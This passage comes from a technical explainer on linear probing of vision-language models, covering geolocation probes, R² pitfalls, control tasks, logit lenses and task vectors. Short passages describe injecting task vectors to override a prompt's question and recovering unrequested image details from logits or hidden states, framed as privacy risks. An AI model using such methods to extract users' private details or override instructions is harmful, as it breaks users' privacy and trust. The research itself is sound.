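4. Fit the probe to the training photos with that penalty.
5. Predict the coordinates of the test photos and compute R².

The standard method for step 4 is ridge regression. If $Y$ contains the true latitudes and longitudes, ridge regression finds the weights

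$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \; \lVert Y - AW \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^\top Y$$

The first term is the squared error on the training photos, and the second is a penalty with strength $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0$, this is ordinary linear regression. The right-hand side gives the solution directly, so fitting a probe for every layer and instruction takes little computing time.

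The researcher should first subtract the training averages from $A$ and $Y$, which has the same effect as adding a constant to the predictions. Without the constant, a strong penalty pulls every prediction towards latitude 0 and longitude 0, in the sea off West Africa. In a sample of mostly European photos, that could push R² far below zero. Locatelli and colleagues give the formula without a constant, probably as shorthand, since common software adds one by default. Still, it is worth checking their public code before drawing conclusions from Gemma's negative scores.

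They chose $\lambda$ by leave-one-out cross-validation. For each candidate value, this method makes a prediction for every training photo using a probe fitted to all the others. An algebraic shortcut gives these predictions without refitting the probe for each photo. The candidates have to cover a wide range. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tried 29 values from 0.01 to 100,000 when he repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's analysis of place names. He also chose the layer using part of the training data, because choosing the layer with the best test score would inflate the result.

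Locatelli and colleagues divided each set of 5,000 photos into five parts, used each part once as the test set, and averaged the five R² values. The 95% confidence intervals were never wider than ±0.03.

### What R² means in kilometres

R² compares the probe's squared errors with those of always guessing the average:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here is an example with four photos, at latitudes 10, 30, 50 and 70:

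| Predicted latitudes | R² | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 30, 50, 60 | 0.9 | 7° (nearly 800 km) |
| 40, 40, 40, 40 | 0 | 22° (about 2,500 km) |
| 60, 20, 70, 30 | −1.3 | 34° (about 3,800 km) |

The average latitude is 40, and the squared distances from it add up to 2,000. The first probe is wrong by 10 degrees twice, so its squared errors add up to 200 and R² is 1 − 200/2,000 = 0.9. The last probe's squared errors add up to 4,600, more than twice the total for guessing the average.

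Photos from all over the world are so spread out that errors of several hundred kilometres barely reduce R². A probe with an R² of 0.9 could therefore still place a photo from Paris in Berlin.

Locatelli and colleagues also report median errors for five models on the Landmarks photos. They don't specify an instruction or a layer for these figures. Their probing experiments used no text by default, so the models most likely received the photos without an instruction.

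| Model | R² | Median error, all photos | Europe | South America | Oceania |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, pretrained | 0.75 | 963 km | 753 km | 3,965 km | 7,259 km |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.74 | 1,029 km | 800 km | 4,119 km | 9,213 km |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.75 | 1,030 km | 799 km | 5,033 km | 7,140 km |
| CLIP-large | 0.72 | 1,092 km | 828 km | 8,152 km | 5,258 km |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.75 | 1,174 km | 960 km | 4,225 km | 9,720 km |

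Even the overall errors make the probe look more accurate than it is. Most of these photos come from Europe, so the average location is probably somewhere in southern Europe. Guessing that location every time would give an error of less than roughly 2,500 km for most photos. Reporting the median error of that guess next to the probe's would show how much the probe adds.

When the prompt asks for coordinates, Qwen's R² rises from about 0.75 to 0.88, which means the root-mean-square error falls by about 30%. Typical errors would probably still be several hundred kilometres.

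R² and distance can also rank hidden states differently. Barenholtz compared Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with fixed vectors computed from Wikipedia articles. Both had an R² of about 0.79 on place coordinates, but the median error was 1,192 km for Pythia and 2,448 km for the fixed vectors. The size of the worst errors strongly affects R² but not the median.

*Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) points out that longitude wraps around at 180°. If a probe places a photo from Fiji at −179° instead of 179°, it is only about 200 km off, but R² treats this as an error of 358 degrees. One remedy is to predict three coordinates for a point on a sphere and convert them back to latitude and longitude. Locatelli and colleagues acknowledge that distance along the Earth's surface suits the problem better, but they chose squared error in degrees because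 it makes the probes easier to fit.

### The same score can mean different things on different photos

LLaVA's much lower R² for objects than for streets could simply mean that a close-up of a cup contains few clues. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading each score against two reference points. The floor $R^2_{\text{floor}}$ is what simple inputs already predict, and the ceiling $R^2_{\text{ceiling}}$ is what the full input could predict at best. The share of the gap that the probe recovers is

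$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}$$

Garg tested this on small transformers that combine the results of simulated studies, where he could compute both reference points exactly. When he changed the data, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, but the recovered share rose from 78% to 82%. The new data contained less information, and the hidden states represented about the same share of it as before.

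For photos, scene category would be a sensible floor. If it predicts the coordinates with an R² of 0.2, only the part of the probe's score above 0.2 is evidence of more specific location information. The ceiling is harder to estimate. A strong geolocation system gives a rough value, but if that value is too low, $U$ comes out too high. When a researcher compares instructions on the same photos, the available clues don't change, so the ceiling can't explain a difference in scores between instructions.

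### Why a low score need not mean that the information is gone

A probe's score can be misleadingly high or low. Most of the possible causes are fairly simple to check for, and Locatelli and colleagues report some of these checks.

| Possible problem | Check | Reported by Locatelli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The location is encoded non-linearly | a non-linear probe | yes |
| The location is at other tokens | a probe on pooled tokens | yes |
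| The probe's weights depend on chance | refitting with other random seeds | yes |
| Photos or places leak between the splits | shuffled labels or a control task | no |
| The probe finds only the country or continent | held-out regions | no |
| The probe reads the model's forming answer | testing the probe under another instruction | no |

A linear probe can only add up weighted dimensions. If one dimension of the hidden state encodes the distance from the equator and another encodes the hemisphere as +1 or −1, latitude is the product of the two. The state then determines latitude exactly, but no weighted sum reproduces it. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) reports a less artificial case, in a language model trained on shortest routes. The average error in predicted positions rose from 3.01 to 18.68 with a linear probe, and a non-linear probe did much better.

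In Gurnee and Tegmark's experiment, a neural network with 256 hidden units barely improved on the linear probe, raising R² for places around the world from 0.911 to 0.926 in the largest Llama 2 model. For places in New York City, it scored lower than the linear probe, 0.312 against 0.359. Locatelli and colleagues found no significant improvement from a non-linear probe in any model, but they report only one non-linear score for each model and set of photos, rather than one for each layer. Their result therefore doesn't rule out non-linear coding in Gemma's late layers, where the linear score collapsed.

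For the pooled-token check, they took each dimension's lowest and highest values across all tokens and gave both to the probe. In the image-only networks, R² was lower than with the summary token. They don't discuss the VLMs, where the check matters more because the final token may miss information that remains at the image tokens. Pooling doubles the number of dimensions, which makes the probe harder to fit.

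**Rescaled states.** Late layers can also make the states larger without changing the information they contain. If a layer multiplies every state by $c$, the probe needs weights only $1/c$ as large, so a penalty of $\lambda$ acts like $\lambda/c^2$. States ten times larger make the penalty a hundred times weaker. If the researcher doesn't try large enough penalties, the probe fits noise in the training photos and can score below zero on new ones. Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation in the training set prevents this. Locatelli and colleagues name their method for choosing $\lambda$ but not the range they tried, so this problem may have contributed to Gemma's negative scores.

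**Too few photos.** Qwen2.5-VL-7B's language model has 3,584 dimensions, and each set contains 5,000 photos, of which about 4,000 are available for fitting at a time. Assume that the best possible weights would leave a share $\sigma^2$ of the variance unexplained. For ordinary regression with $n$ photos and $d$ normally distributed dimensions, the expected R² on new photos is roughly

$$R^2 \approx 1 - \sigma^2 \, \frac{n-1}{n-d-1}$$

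With $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, the best weights would score 0.9, but the fitted probe would score only about 0.04. If the states contained no information about location, the fitted probe would score about −8.6. The ridge penalty prevents most of this loss in score, but it also suppresses directions along which the states vary little. It multiplies the fitted effect along each principal direction by $s^2/(s^2+\lambda)$, where $s^2$ is the total squared variation of the training states in that direction. With $\lambda = 1{,}000$, the probe keeps 90% of the effect if $s^2$ is 9,000 but only 20% if it is 250.

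A shortage of photos thus affects the scores for both instructions, but not necessarily equally. If asking for the location amplifies a weak signal, the penalty suppresses that signal less, and R² rises even though the states already contained the location.

The simplest check is to fit the probe with 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 photos. If R² is still rising at 4,000, the low score is partly due to the sample size. Another option is to reduce the number of dimensions before fitting. When Barenholtz reduced Llama-2-7B's 4,096 dimensions to the 300 along which the states varied most, R² fell by only 0.01 to 0.02. Locatelli and colleagues found that the 10% of Qwen's dimensions with the largest weights gave 90% of its best R². Information about location seems to be concentrated in few enough dimensions for a smaller probe to work, at least at the best layer.

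They also refitted the probes with five other random seeds. The ranking of the dimensions by weight changed little, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.94 in the VLMs. The weights are thus fairly stable, although a probe can be just as consistent when it picks up a property other than the intended one.

### Neighbouring photos and control tasks

A probe may score highly because some test photos closely resemble training photos. If one photo of a street is in the training set and another is in the test set, the probe can locate the second by its resemblance to the first. Locatelli and colleagues reduce this risk by limiting each geographic cell to five photos, but they don't say whether they kept each cell's photos together when they split the data. With a random five-way split, a test photo from a cell with five photos has a more than 99% chance of having another photo from that cell in the training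 set.

The remedy is to keep each cell, and preferably each photographer, entirely within one part. The same grouping is needed when choosing $\lambda$, because leave-one-out cross-validation also predicts photos from their neighbours. *Recoverable Geographic Location Information in Earth-Observation Embeddings* (2026), which uses satellite data to predict where farms are, groups the data at this step too.

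Shuffling the coordinates among the photos provides a baseline. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) shuffled the coordinates ten times for a probe that predicts the locations of cities from their names. Their linear probe's error was 36 to 56% smaller than the average error with shuffled coordinates, so the language models encoded something about geography. The probe's average error was still 2,500 to 5,000 km, which is usually accurate enough to identify the continent but little more.

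Hewitt and Liang (2019) went further than shuffling in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the hidden states of ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one random label that it kept wherever it occurred, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising words. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

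| Probe and layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The neural network's extra 0.1 points mean little because it could memorise almost any labelling. The layer comparison is more relevant here. The first layer has the higher accuracy, but part of that may be because word identity is easier to read there. Likewise, R² could be higher in one layer because individual places are easier to recognise there.

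Photos need a slightly different control because each one occurs only once, so memorising it would not help on the test set. A geographic version could assign each cell the coordinates of another, randomly chosen cell. If both splits contained photos from every cell, a probe could predict these false coordinates only by recognising the cells. Shuffling the true coordinates within each continent would measure how much the continent alone contributes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar pair of controls for positions in a chain of reasoning.

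A high control score doesn't always mean that the probe is too powerful, since the hidden states themselves may make the words easy to tell apart. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that reached 74.48% on a control task, although other tests suggested that it was more selective than competing methods. So it is better to compare control scores between instructions with the same kind of probe than to set a fixed limit.

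### Testing the probe on places it has not seen

Knowing a location's country is almost enough to predict its coordinates with a high R². Barenholtz placed each of Gurnee and Tegmark's test locations at the average coordinates of its true country and got an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than Llama-2-7B's 0.88. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2's predicted and true latitudes was only 0.35.

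Gurnee and Tegmark anticipated this problem. They trained a probe on places from all countries but one, tested it on the held-out country, and repeated this for the other countries. For each place, they measured proximity error, the share of places whose predicted locations are closer to its true location than its own predicted location is. Random guessing gives a proximity error of 0.5.

| Model | Country included in training | Country held out |
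|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.071 | 0.170 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.068 | 0.156 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.071 | 0.164 |

The error more than doubled but stayed well below 0.5. The probes tended to put the held-out country in the right direction but the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model represents space and that the probe has to memorise how to convert the model's coordinates into degrees. They concede that a hierarchy of regional features could produce the same result. A probe that has never seen Portugal might place it near Spain because the two have similar names.

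Holding out a whole continent removes most of these neighbours. In Barenholtz's test, Llama-2-7B's R² fell from 0.89 to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. This is a harsh test, because a probe trained without the Americas has almost no training examples at their longitudes and has to extrapolate. The drop also doesn't show that the hidden states encode only a place's country. After Barenholtz removed everything in them that a linear model could predict from the country, a new probe still ordered places by latitude within countries, with a correlation of 0.55.

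R² is the wrong score for a single held-out country. If four photos from Portugal have latitudes of 38, 39, 40 and 41, and the probe predicts 42 for all of them, R² is −5 although the root-mean-square error is only about 300 km. The latitudes vary so little that guessing their average is hard to beat. Barenholtz therefore computed R² over the predictions for all held-out continents together and reported each continent's error separately in degrees.

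A probe that finds only the country is still useful for measuring an instruction's effect, since the country is geographic information. Testing on held-out countries helps describe that effect accurately. If "Where is this photo?" raises R² but doesn't improve predictions within countries or in held-out ones, the instruction mainly makes the country easier to read.

### Is the probe reading the model's answer?

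A late-layer probe may only be reading the coordinates that the model is about to write. To check this, a researcher can test the probe under a different instruction, as Yu and Lee did with dog breeds, after subtracting each instruction's average state. Here are invented R² values for one late layer, all at the same closing token:

| Probe trained with | Tested with the sky question | Tested with the request for coordinates |
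|---|---|---|
| Sky question | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Request for coordinates | 0.05 | 0.70 |

The probe trained with the sky question scores no higher when the model receives the request, so the additional location information must lie in directions that probe doesn't use. This is expected if the information is part of the answer the model is forming. If the upper right value were 0.60, the request would mostly have strengthened an existing representation. Locatelli and colleagues trained and tested each probe under the same instruction, so their curves are consistent with either case.

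As a second check, the researcher can convert the model's written answers to coordinates, compute their R², and use it as Garg's floor. If the answers reach an R² of 0.85 and the probe reaches 0.88, the probe adds little to what the model writes.

Photos that the model gets wrong are especially useful. If the model says that a square in Lisbon is in Rome, the probe may still predict Lisbon, which would mean that the hidden state contains better information than the answer. If the probe also predicts Rome, it may be reflecting the model's answer, or the square may simply look Roman. Testing the probe on the same photo with the sky question helps distinguish these explanations, because the model then doesn't have to name a city. If the probe predicts Rome only when the model is asked for the city, it is probably reflecting the answer.

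## What the final layers keep when the instruction asks for something else

If late layers discard whatever the instruction doesn't need, a probe of those layers should find little about the cubes behind a blue sphere when the question is about the sphere. Fedzechkina and colleagues at Apple tested this by asking one narrow question about each picture and training probes to predict details the question didn't ask about.

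### One narrow question about each picture

The experiments used 2,400 computer-generated scenes from CLEVR, each with three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders. The objects come in eight colours, two sizes and two materials, metal and rubber. The experiments also used everyday photos from COCO, which has labels for 80 kinds of object. The models were Qwen3-VL-8B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and LLaVA-1.6-7B.

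The question was always "Is there a … in the image? Reply in one word". For CLEVR, the team filled the gap with either the shortest description that fits only one object in the scene, such as "gray rubber cube", or a description of an absent object. For COCO, the absent object was one that often appears alongside an object in the photo.

The probes predicted properties of the object in question, properties of the other objects, and how much noise or blur the team had added to the image. Noise is relevant to the answer because it makes objects harder to see. On COCO photos that contained the object, LLaVA's average probability of "yes" fell from 84% without noise to 3% with the strongest Gaussian noise.

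### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The answer itself is a single bit, but to produce it the model computes a logit for every entry in its vocabulary. If $U$ is the matrix that turns the final token's last state into these logits, then

$$z = U\,\mathrm{norm}(h^{L})$$

Here $L$ is the last layer, and "norm" is a rescaling step. The highest logits in this experiment belong to "Yes" and "No".

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same calculation to an earlier layer by replacing $h^L$ with $h^\ell$. The result is the prediction the model would make if no later layer added anything. Zhang and colleagues used this method to follow the answer through LLaVA's layers.

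An earlier layer may encode its information in a form that $U$ doesn't fit. The tuned lens, which Nora Belrose and colleagues developed in 2023, therefore converts the state first:

$$z^{\ell} = U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h^{\ell} + b_\ell)$$

Researchers train $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ separately for each layer so that the result predicts the model's final output as well as possible. Fedzechkina and colleagues trained their tuned lenses on ordinary text, then recorded the logits of "yes" and "no" after every layer. They call this series of logits a trajectory, and it contains 72 numbers for two words and 36 layers.

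### What survives at each level

The team gave the probes progressively less information, from full hidden states down to two logits. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B. The first three properties belong to the object the question is about, and the last column covers whether a COCO photo shows a person when the question is about something else. All figures are accuracies except those for the number of other objects, which are average errors.

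| Information given to the probe | Colour | Material | Size | Number of other objects (error) | Person in photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 12% | 50% | 50% | 2.00 | 50% |
| Hidden state, best layer | 85% | 84% | 89% | 0.60 | 94% |
| Trajectory, all spellings of "yes" and "no" | 84% | 79% | 87% | 0.74 | 91% |
| Trajectory, "yes" and "no" only | 62% | 69% | 81% | 1.13 | 75% |
| Final logits, top 2 | 14% | 50% | 56% | 1.78 | 50% |
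| Final logits, all spellings of "yes" and "no" | 36% | 57% | 65% | 1.67 | 50% |
| Final logits, twice the number of layers | 85% | 71% | 81% | 1.27 | 73% |
| Final logits, 13 to 15 times the number of layers | 85% | 82% | 87% | 0.84 | 92% |

The top two logits reveal almost nothing beyond the answer, but a few hundred logits reveal nearly as much about the object in question as the best hidden state does. The other two models gave similar results. Probes on their largest sets of logits detected people with 92% accuracy for LLaVA and 90% for Llama.

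Some information about the other objects does disappear. For two of the four background properties in CLEVR, the best hidden state gave an accuracy of about 65%, but even Qwen's largest set of final logits gave only about 50%, which is chance.

In Fedzechkina and colleagues' table, the top two logits explained roughly a fifth of the variation in noise on CLEVR, with squared error falling only from 1.00 to about 0.78 in all three models. This doesn't support their statement that even the top two logits predict noise with high accuracy. Qwen's error fell to 0.10 only with the logits for all spellings of "yes" and "no".

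They also conclude that final logits leak about as much information as a trajectory with the same number of values. For the person in the photo, a linear probe scored 73% on the logits and 75% on the trajectory. But a small neural network scored 90% on that trajectory, and they didn't report its score on the logits. The trajectory may therefore contain more information than the linear comparison suggests.

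### Some of the information comes from the question

The question here changes from picture to picture, unlike the request for coordinates in the geolocation experiment, so a probe can use information from the question's wording. For example, every CLEVR question names the object's shape, so the probes' perfect accuracy on shape doesn't require any information from the image.

The shortest-description rule reveals more about the scene. If "sphere" is enough to identify an object, no other object in the scene is a sphere. A longer description, such as "large green metal cylinder", means the scene is probably crowded. In COCO, a photo is more likely to include a person if the question is about a skateboard. A probe trained on the questions alone would show how much these clues contribute, but the team doesn't report one.

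Properties that the question mentions were easier to predict than those it doesn't. However, the unmentioned colours, materials and sizes were still predictable above chance from the logits for all spellings of "yes" and "no", and with high accuracy from about half as many logits as the model has layers. This is the best evidence that visual details reach the model's output even when the answer doesn't need them, since the question "Is there a blue cylinder?" doesn't reveal the cylinder's size.

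### Why did Gemma's score fall?

These results contradict a general rule that late layers discard what the instruction doesn't need. Yet Locatelli and colleagues found that Gemma's R² for location fell throughout the later layers, sometimes below zero, when the model received the photo without text. Several differences between the experiments could explain the discrepancy.

The hidden-state scores in the table come from the best layer. In an appendix, Fedzechkina and colleagues show that this is consistently an intermediate layer. They add that the last layer is typically about as good, but the supporting figure covers only noise and the object in question.

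The final logits help with the other properties, because they are a linear function of the last state. Suppose a probe applies the weights $w$ to $k$ logits, and $U_k$ contains the matching rows of $U$. Then

$$w^\top z_k = w^\top U_k\,\mathrm{norm}(h^{L}) = (U_k^\top w)^\top\,\mathrm{norm}(h^{L})$$

The right-hand side is a linear probe on the last state after rescaling. If several hundred logits are enough to detect a person with 92% accuracy, some linear probe on the last state can reach that accuracy too. The choice of layer therefore can't explain why information about people survives while Gemma's information about location doesn't.

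Every picture in the Apple study came with a question, and the probes read the state from which the model produces its answer. Gemma's falling curve comes from photos without text, where the last token may belong to the image. Any question, such as one about a sphere, might make the model collect a broad range of visual information at the final token, including much that it doesn't need. The Apple study can't confirm this because it had no condition without a question.

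**Visible properties or geographic knowledge.** A model has to infer a street's latitude, whereas a cube's colour is visible in the image. Gemma's R² was well above zero before it fell, so the state did contain location information at an earlier layer, even though the prompt didn't ask for it. Geographic information may still be easier to lose than visible properties, because a model preparing a one-word answer has little use for the latitude in a readable form.

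The two studies used different probes and amounts of data. The Apple team standardised every dimension before fitting, and from CLEVR alone they had 15,600 questions about objects that were present, plus noisy copies of the pictures. Locatelli and colleagues had 5,000 photos for each set. The scores also behave differently when a probe fails. Accuracy on a yes-or-no property usually settles near 50%, while R² can fall far below zero, so Gemma's curve may make the loss look larger than it is.

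Gemma wasn't in the Apple study. Llama 3.2 receives image information again in its later layers, which would make it easier to keep visual details, but LLaVA-1.6 has no such connections and its results were much the same. Not all the models in the geolocation experiment behaved like Gemma, so the steep fall could be partly peculiar to that family.

The lack of a question seems the most plausible of these explanations, because it also changes the token and the model's task. To test it, a researcher could give Gemma the Flickr street photos with "Is there a car in the image? Reply in one word", and probe the final token for both location and the presence of people. If both are easy to decode, almost any question keeps the late layers informative. If only the presence of people is easy to decode, the model treats geography differently. If neither is easy to decode, Gemma probably differs from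 the three models in the Apple study.

### How the final token represents the task

If a question changes what the model collects at the final token, the state there should also contain some representation of the task. In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2025) isolated such a representation, which they call a task vector.

The researchers started with six tasks, such as giving a country's capital, an animal's scientific name or a food's colour. They defined each task with five written examples in the form "Q: Greece, A: Athens", followed by a new item and a final "A:". They saved the model's internal state at that last colon after one layer, usually near the middle of the model. Then they showed the model a picture, such as a flag, without any examples or instruction, and replaced the state at the corresponding colon with the saved one.

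| Model | Picture alone | Picture with written examples | Picture with task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0% | 18% | 32% |
| Mantis-Fuyu | 0% | 9% | 31% |
| Idefics2 | 1% | 18% | 51% |

The figures are the percentages of correct answers, averaged over the six tasks. Always giving the most common answer from the examples would score 14%. A single vector thus worked better than the full examples it came from. The models often ignored those examples when a picture followed.

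The saved vector comes from a run without a picture, so it contains nothing about the flag. The replacement removes any information from the picture that the colon's state had collected, and later layers have to get it from other tokens. The successful answers therefore show that a model can represent the task at the final token first and retrieve the relevant visual information afterwards. This fits the idea that a request for the location makes the model collect location information, although none of the six tasks involves identifying where a photo was taken.

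The vector can come from an instruction instead of examples. With vectors from a one-line instruction, such as "The capital city of the country:", Idefics2 averaged 39% accuracy. Swapping two pairs of neighbouring letters in the instruction lowered this only to 35%, so the vector doesn't depend much on exact spelling.

Luo and colleagues also used instruction vectors to override a question already in the prompt. On everyday photos, 36% of Idefics2's answers addressed the new question, compared with 9% when the new question was put in the system prompt, the general instructions at the start of the input. They used GPT-4o to check only which question each answer addressed, so the answers may still have been wrong.

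With the logit lens, the team followed the colon's state through Idefics2 after written or pictorial examples. They compared the probabilities of three words, one each for the input, the task and the answer:

| Part of the model | Dominant word | Example for a country's capital |
|---|---|---|
| First 50% of layers | input | the colon |
| Next 40% | task | "headquarters" |
| Last 10% | answer | "Rome" |

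The last third of the layers therefore includes the answer phase and most of the second half of the task phase. A probe that finds the location at the start of this range isn't necessarily detecting a finished answer. However, the boundaries come from one model, and the lens shows only which of the three words is most probable, not whether other information has gone. A state that the lens translates as "headquarters" may still contain the colours of the flag, just as the states in the Apple study contained more than "yes".

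### Prompted states for a game-playing agent

In *Vision-Language Models Provide Promptable Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Mees and colleagues (2024) used a VLM's instruction-dependent states as input for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring a reward. The program learns faster if its input makes the important features easy to read.

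For the computer game Minecraft, they gave InstructBLIP each view of the game with a question such as "Is there a cow in this image?" They ignored the text of the answer and passed the states from the last two layers, including those for the image, question and answer, to a small network that chose the actions. The table gives the typical number of successes in three tasks.

| Task | Image encoder only | VLM without a question | Question, no answer generated | Question and answer |
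|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight a spider | 51.2 | 72.6 | 66.6 | 97.6 |
| Milk a cow | 95.2 | 116.6 | 160.2 | 223.4 |
| Shear a sheep | 23.0 | 23.8 | 26.1 | 37.0 |

The full method did best in each task, but its advantage over the unprompted VLM is within the uncertainty for the spider task. Much of the gain depends on generating the answer, so the late states are useful partly because they contain the model's own "yes" or "no". The answer alone doesn't explain the whole gain, because an image encoder combined with a perfect detector for the animal scored lower than the full method in all three tasks. The experiments didn't include an unrelated question, so it's unclear how much the topic of the question matters.

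In another experiment, a robot had to find objects such as a toilet or a bed in a simulated home, using a newer VLM prompted with questions such as "Would a toilet be found here?" The robot succeeded in 27.8% of attempts with this kind of prompt, and in 41.9% when the prompt also asked "Why or why not?" With the image encoder alone, it succeeded in 11.6%. Asking for reasons makes the model write about the room and its furniture, which gives the robot more information than a one-word answer.

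The Minecraft study also includes a small test of whether late layers keep information that the prompt doesn't ask for. Chen and colleagues recorded clips in which an animal stayed on the left, in the middle or on the right of the screen. The model was asked only whether the animal was there, but a linear classifier predicted its position well from the last-layer states of the generated answer. When they asked for the position directly, the model always gave the same reply. So the states apparently contained the animal's position even though the model couldn't state it.

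But each position had only one clip, so the classifier may have learned to tell three landscapes apart. Clips from new places would be a much better test.

### Predicting brain activity under ten instructions

Oota, Jindal and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating Instruction-Tuning (in Multi-Modal Models) with Vision-Language Processing (in the Brain)*, used the states to predict human brain activity. Their data came from four people who had each viewed 10,000 COCO photos three times in a brain scanner, without the instructions that the models received.

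The team gave InstructBLIP, mPLUG-Owl and IDEFICS the same photos with ten instructions, such as writing a caption, naming the dominant colour or counting animals. They averaged the states of the generated words and fitted a ridge regression to predict activity in each small volume of the visual cortex. For each person, they trained the regression on 9,000 photos and tested it on 1,000.

States from the caption instruction gave the best predictions in several areas that respond to bodies, faces and places. In InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl, the question about the dominant colour did best in early visual areas, which process simple features. However, these maps show the best instruction at each point, and one of the ten would score best even if the scores differed only by chance.

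In InstructBLIP and IDEFICS, middle layers best predicted responses in higher visual areas, while later layers best predicted those in early visual areas. In mPLUG-Owl, later layers were best for both, so the late layers of these models still contain information useful for predicting responses to a photo.

Oota and colleagues conclude that most of the variance in brain activity that the states explain is shared between instructions. If true, this would fit the Apple results well, since it would mean that the instruction changes only part of what the model represents. But they calculate the overlap by adding the scores of two instructions and subtracting the score of both together:

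$$\text{shared} = r_1 + r_2 - r_{1,2}$$

This formula works for explained variance, but their scores are based on correlations. Suppose two unrelated predictors each have a correlation of 0.5 with the brain activity. Each explains 25% of the variance, so together they explain 50%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71. The formula then gives an overlap of 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.71 = 0.29, even though the predictors are unrelated. The published overlaps for InstructBLIP range from 0.29 to 0.45, so they are weak evidence of how much the instructions share.

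### Recovering what nobody asked about

Information that the answer doesn't need can be a privacy problem. Someone who sees a model's internal states or logits, but not the photo, could train a probe to recover details that appear in neither the question nor the answer.

According to Fedzechkina and colleagues, many commercial services return the 20 highest logits. They simulated this by setting all the others to the lowest of those 20 values. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the probes still identified the object's colour with 48% accuracy, compared with 12% for guessing, and its size with 67%. Accuracy for people in COCO photos fell from 92% to 58%, only slightly better than chance. On two CLEVR properties, 100 training examples were enough to beat guessing, and the benefit of adding more levelled off at around 5,000.

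The risk is greater if the other party sees hidden states, which can happen when a user's device runs the first layers of a model and a server runs the rest. *Don't Send What You Don't Need* (2026) simulates a dishonest server that receives the states of LLaVA-1.5-7B's image tokens after layer 16. The server could tell whether a medical image was a CT scan, an MRI scan or an X-ray with at least 95% accuracy. Removing image tokens that mattered less to the user's question did not prevent this, because the type of scan affects the whole image.

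Geographic location is more sensitive, and *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) lists it among the traits that VLMs can infer from ordinary photos. None of these experiments tried to recover location after an unrelated question. The Apple team describe their coloured objects and people as stand-ins for sensitive properties, including geography, but Gemma's results cast doubt on whether the final layers always retain location as well as they retain the presence of a person.

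A service that returns only the chosen word reveals much less per answer. Fedzechkina and colleagues point out that repeating a question can still reveal the word probabilities, because models usually choose words partly at random. This works best for likely words. A word with a probability of one in a million would appear about once in a million answers, so recovering the lower logits this way would take a very large number of queries.

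## Testing whether the retained information reaches the answer

If a probe can predict a photo's country from a late layer, the hidden state there differs between countries. That difference may still have no effect on the model's answer. Suppose a state consists of two numbers, $(a, b)$, where $b$ encodes the country and the later layers respond only to $a$. A probe would predict the country from $b$ without error, but changing $b$ would not affect the answer. Real states have thousands of dimensions, but later layers likewise respond strongly to changes in some directions and hardly at all to changes in others.

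Information can also go unused because a stronger signal outweighs it, or because no later attention step copies it from its token. The probe's score can be the same in all these cases, so a researcher has to change the hidden state to find out whether the model uses the information.

### Models that answer worse than their probes

In *Responses Fall Short of Understanding*, Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida (2026) asked models yes-or-no questions about images of shapes, words, documents and charts, such as whether a red box surrounds a title. They trained linear probes at every layer to predict the correct answer, then compared the probes' predictions with the models' answers. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, using the last-token probe from the best layer.

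| Task | Best probe | Model's answers | Answers after fine-tuning all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | 92.8% | 68.0% | 92.3% |
| Spelling of a word | 79.8% | 54.4% | 68.1% |
| Part of a document | 92.9% | 66.5% | 83.4% |
| Comparison within a chart | 70.5% | 63.3% | 66.5% |

The best probe also outperformed the model's own answers on every task in Gemma 3 27B and LLaVA-NeXT 13B, and it often came from a layer before the last.

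The gap could have causes other than unused information. The probes learned from up to 100,000 labelled examples per task, whereas the model received only the question. The team also kept only questions that a smaller Qwen model had answered wrongly, which probably lowers the larger model's score too. In the spelling task, the wrong words were the smaller model's misreadings, such as "Spencerlan", so a probe could do fairly well by detecting a non-word in the question.

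The document task provides the strongest evidence that the model leaves information unused. Fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers by 17 points, while the best probe stayed at 92.9%. The model apparently had the information before fine-tuning and learned to use it. But Kawasaki and colleagues didn't intervene on the hidden states, so they can't say at which layer the information goes unused.

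### Changing the state and watching the answer

To apply Song and colleagues' test on coloured shapes to geography, researchers would take the average state for photos from Japan, subtract the average for photos from Peru, and add the result to the state for a Peruvian photo. If this changes 30% of answers to Japan, and adding a random vector of the same length changes 10%, only the 20-point difference is evidence that the model uses the retained information to answer.

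### Moving a pyramid to Rome

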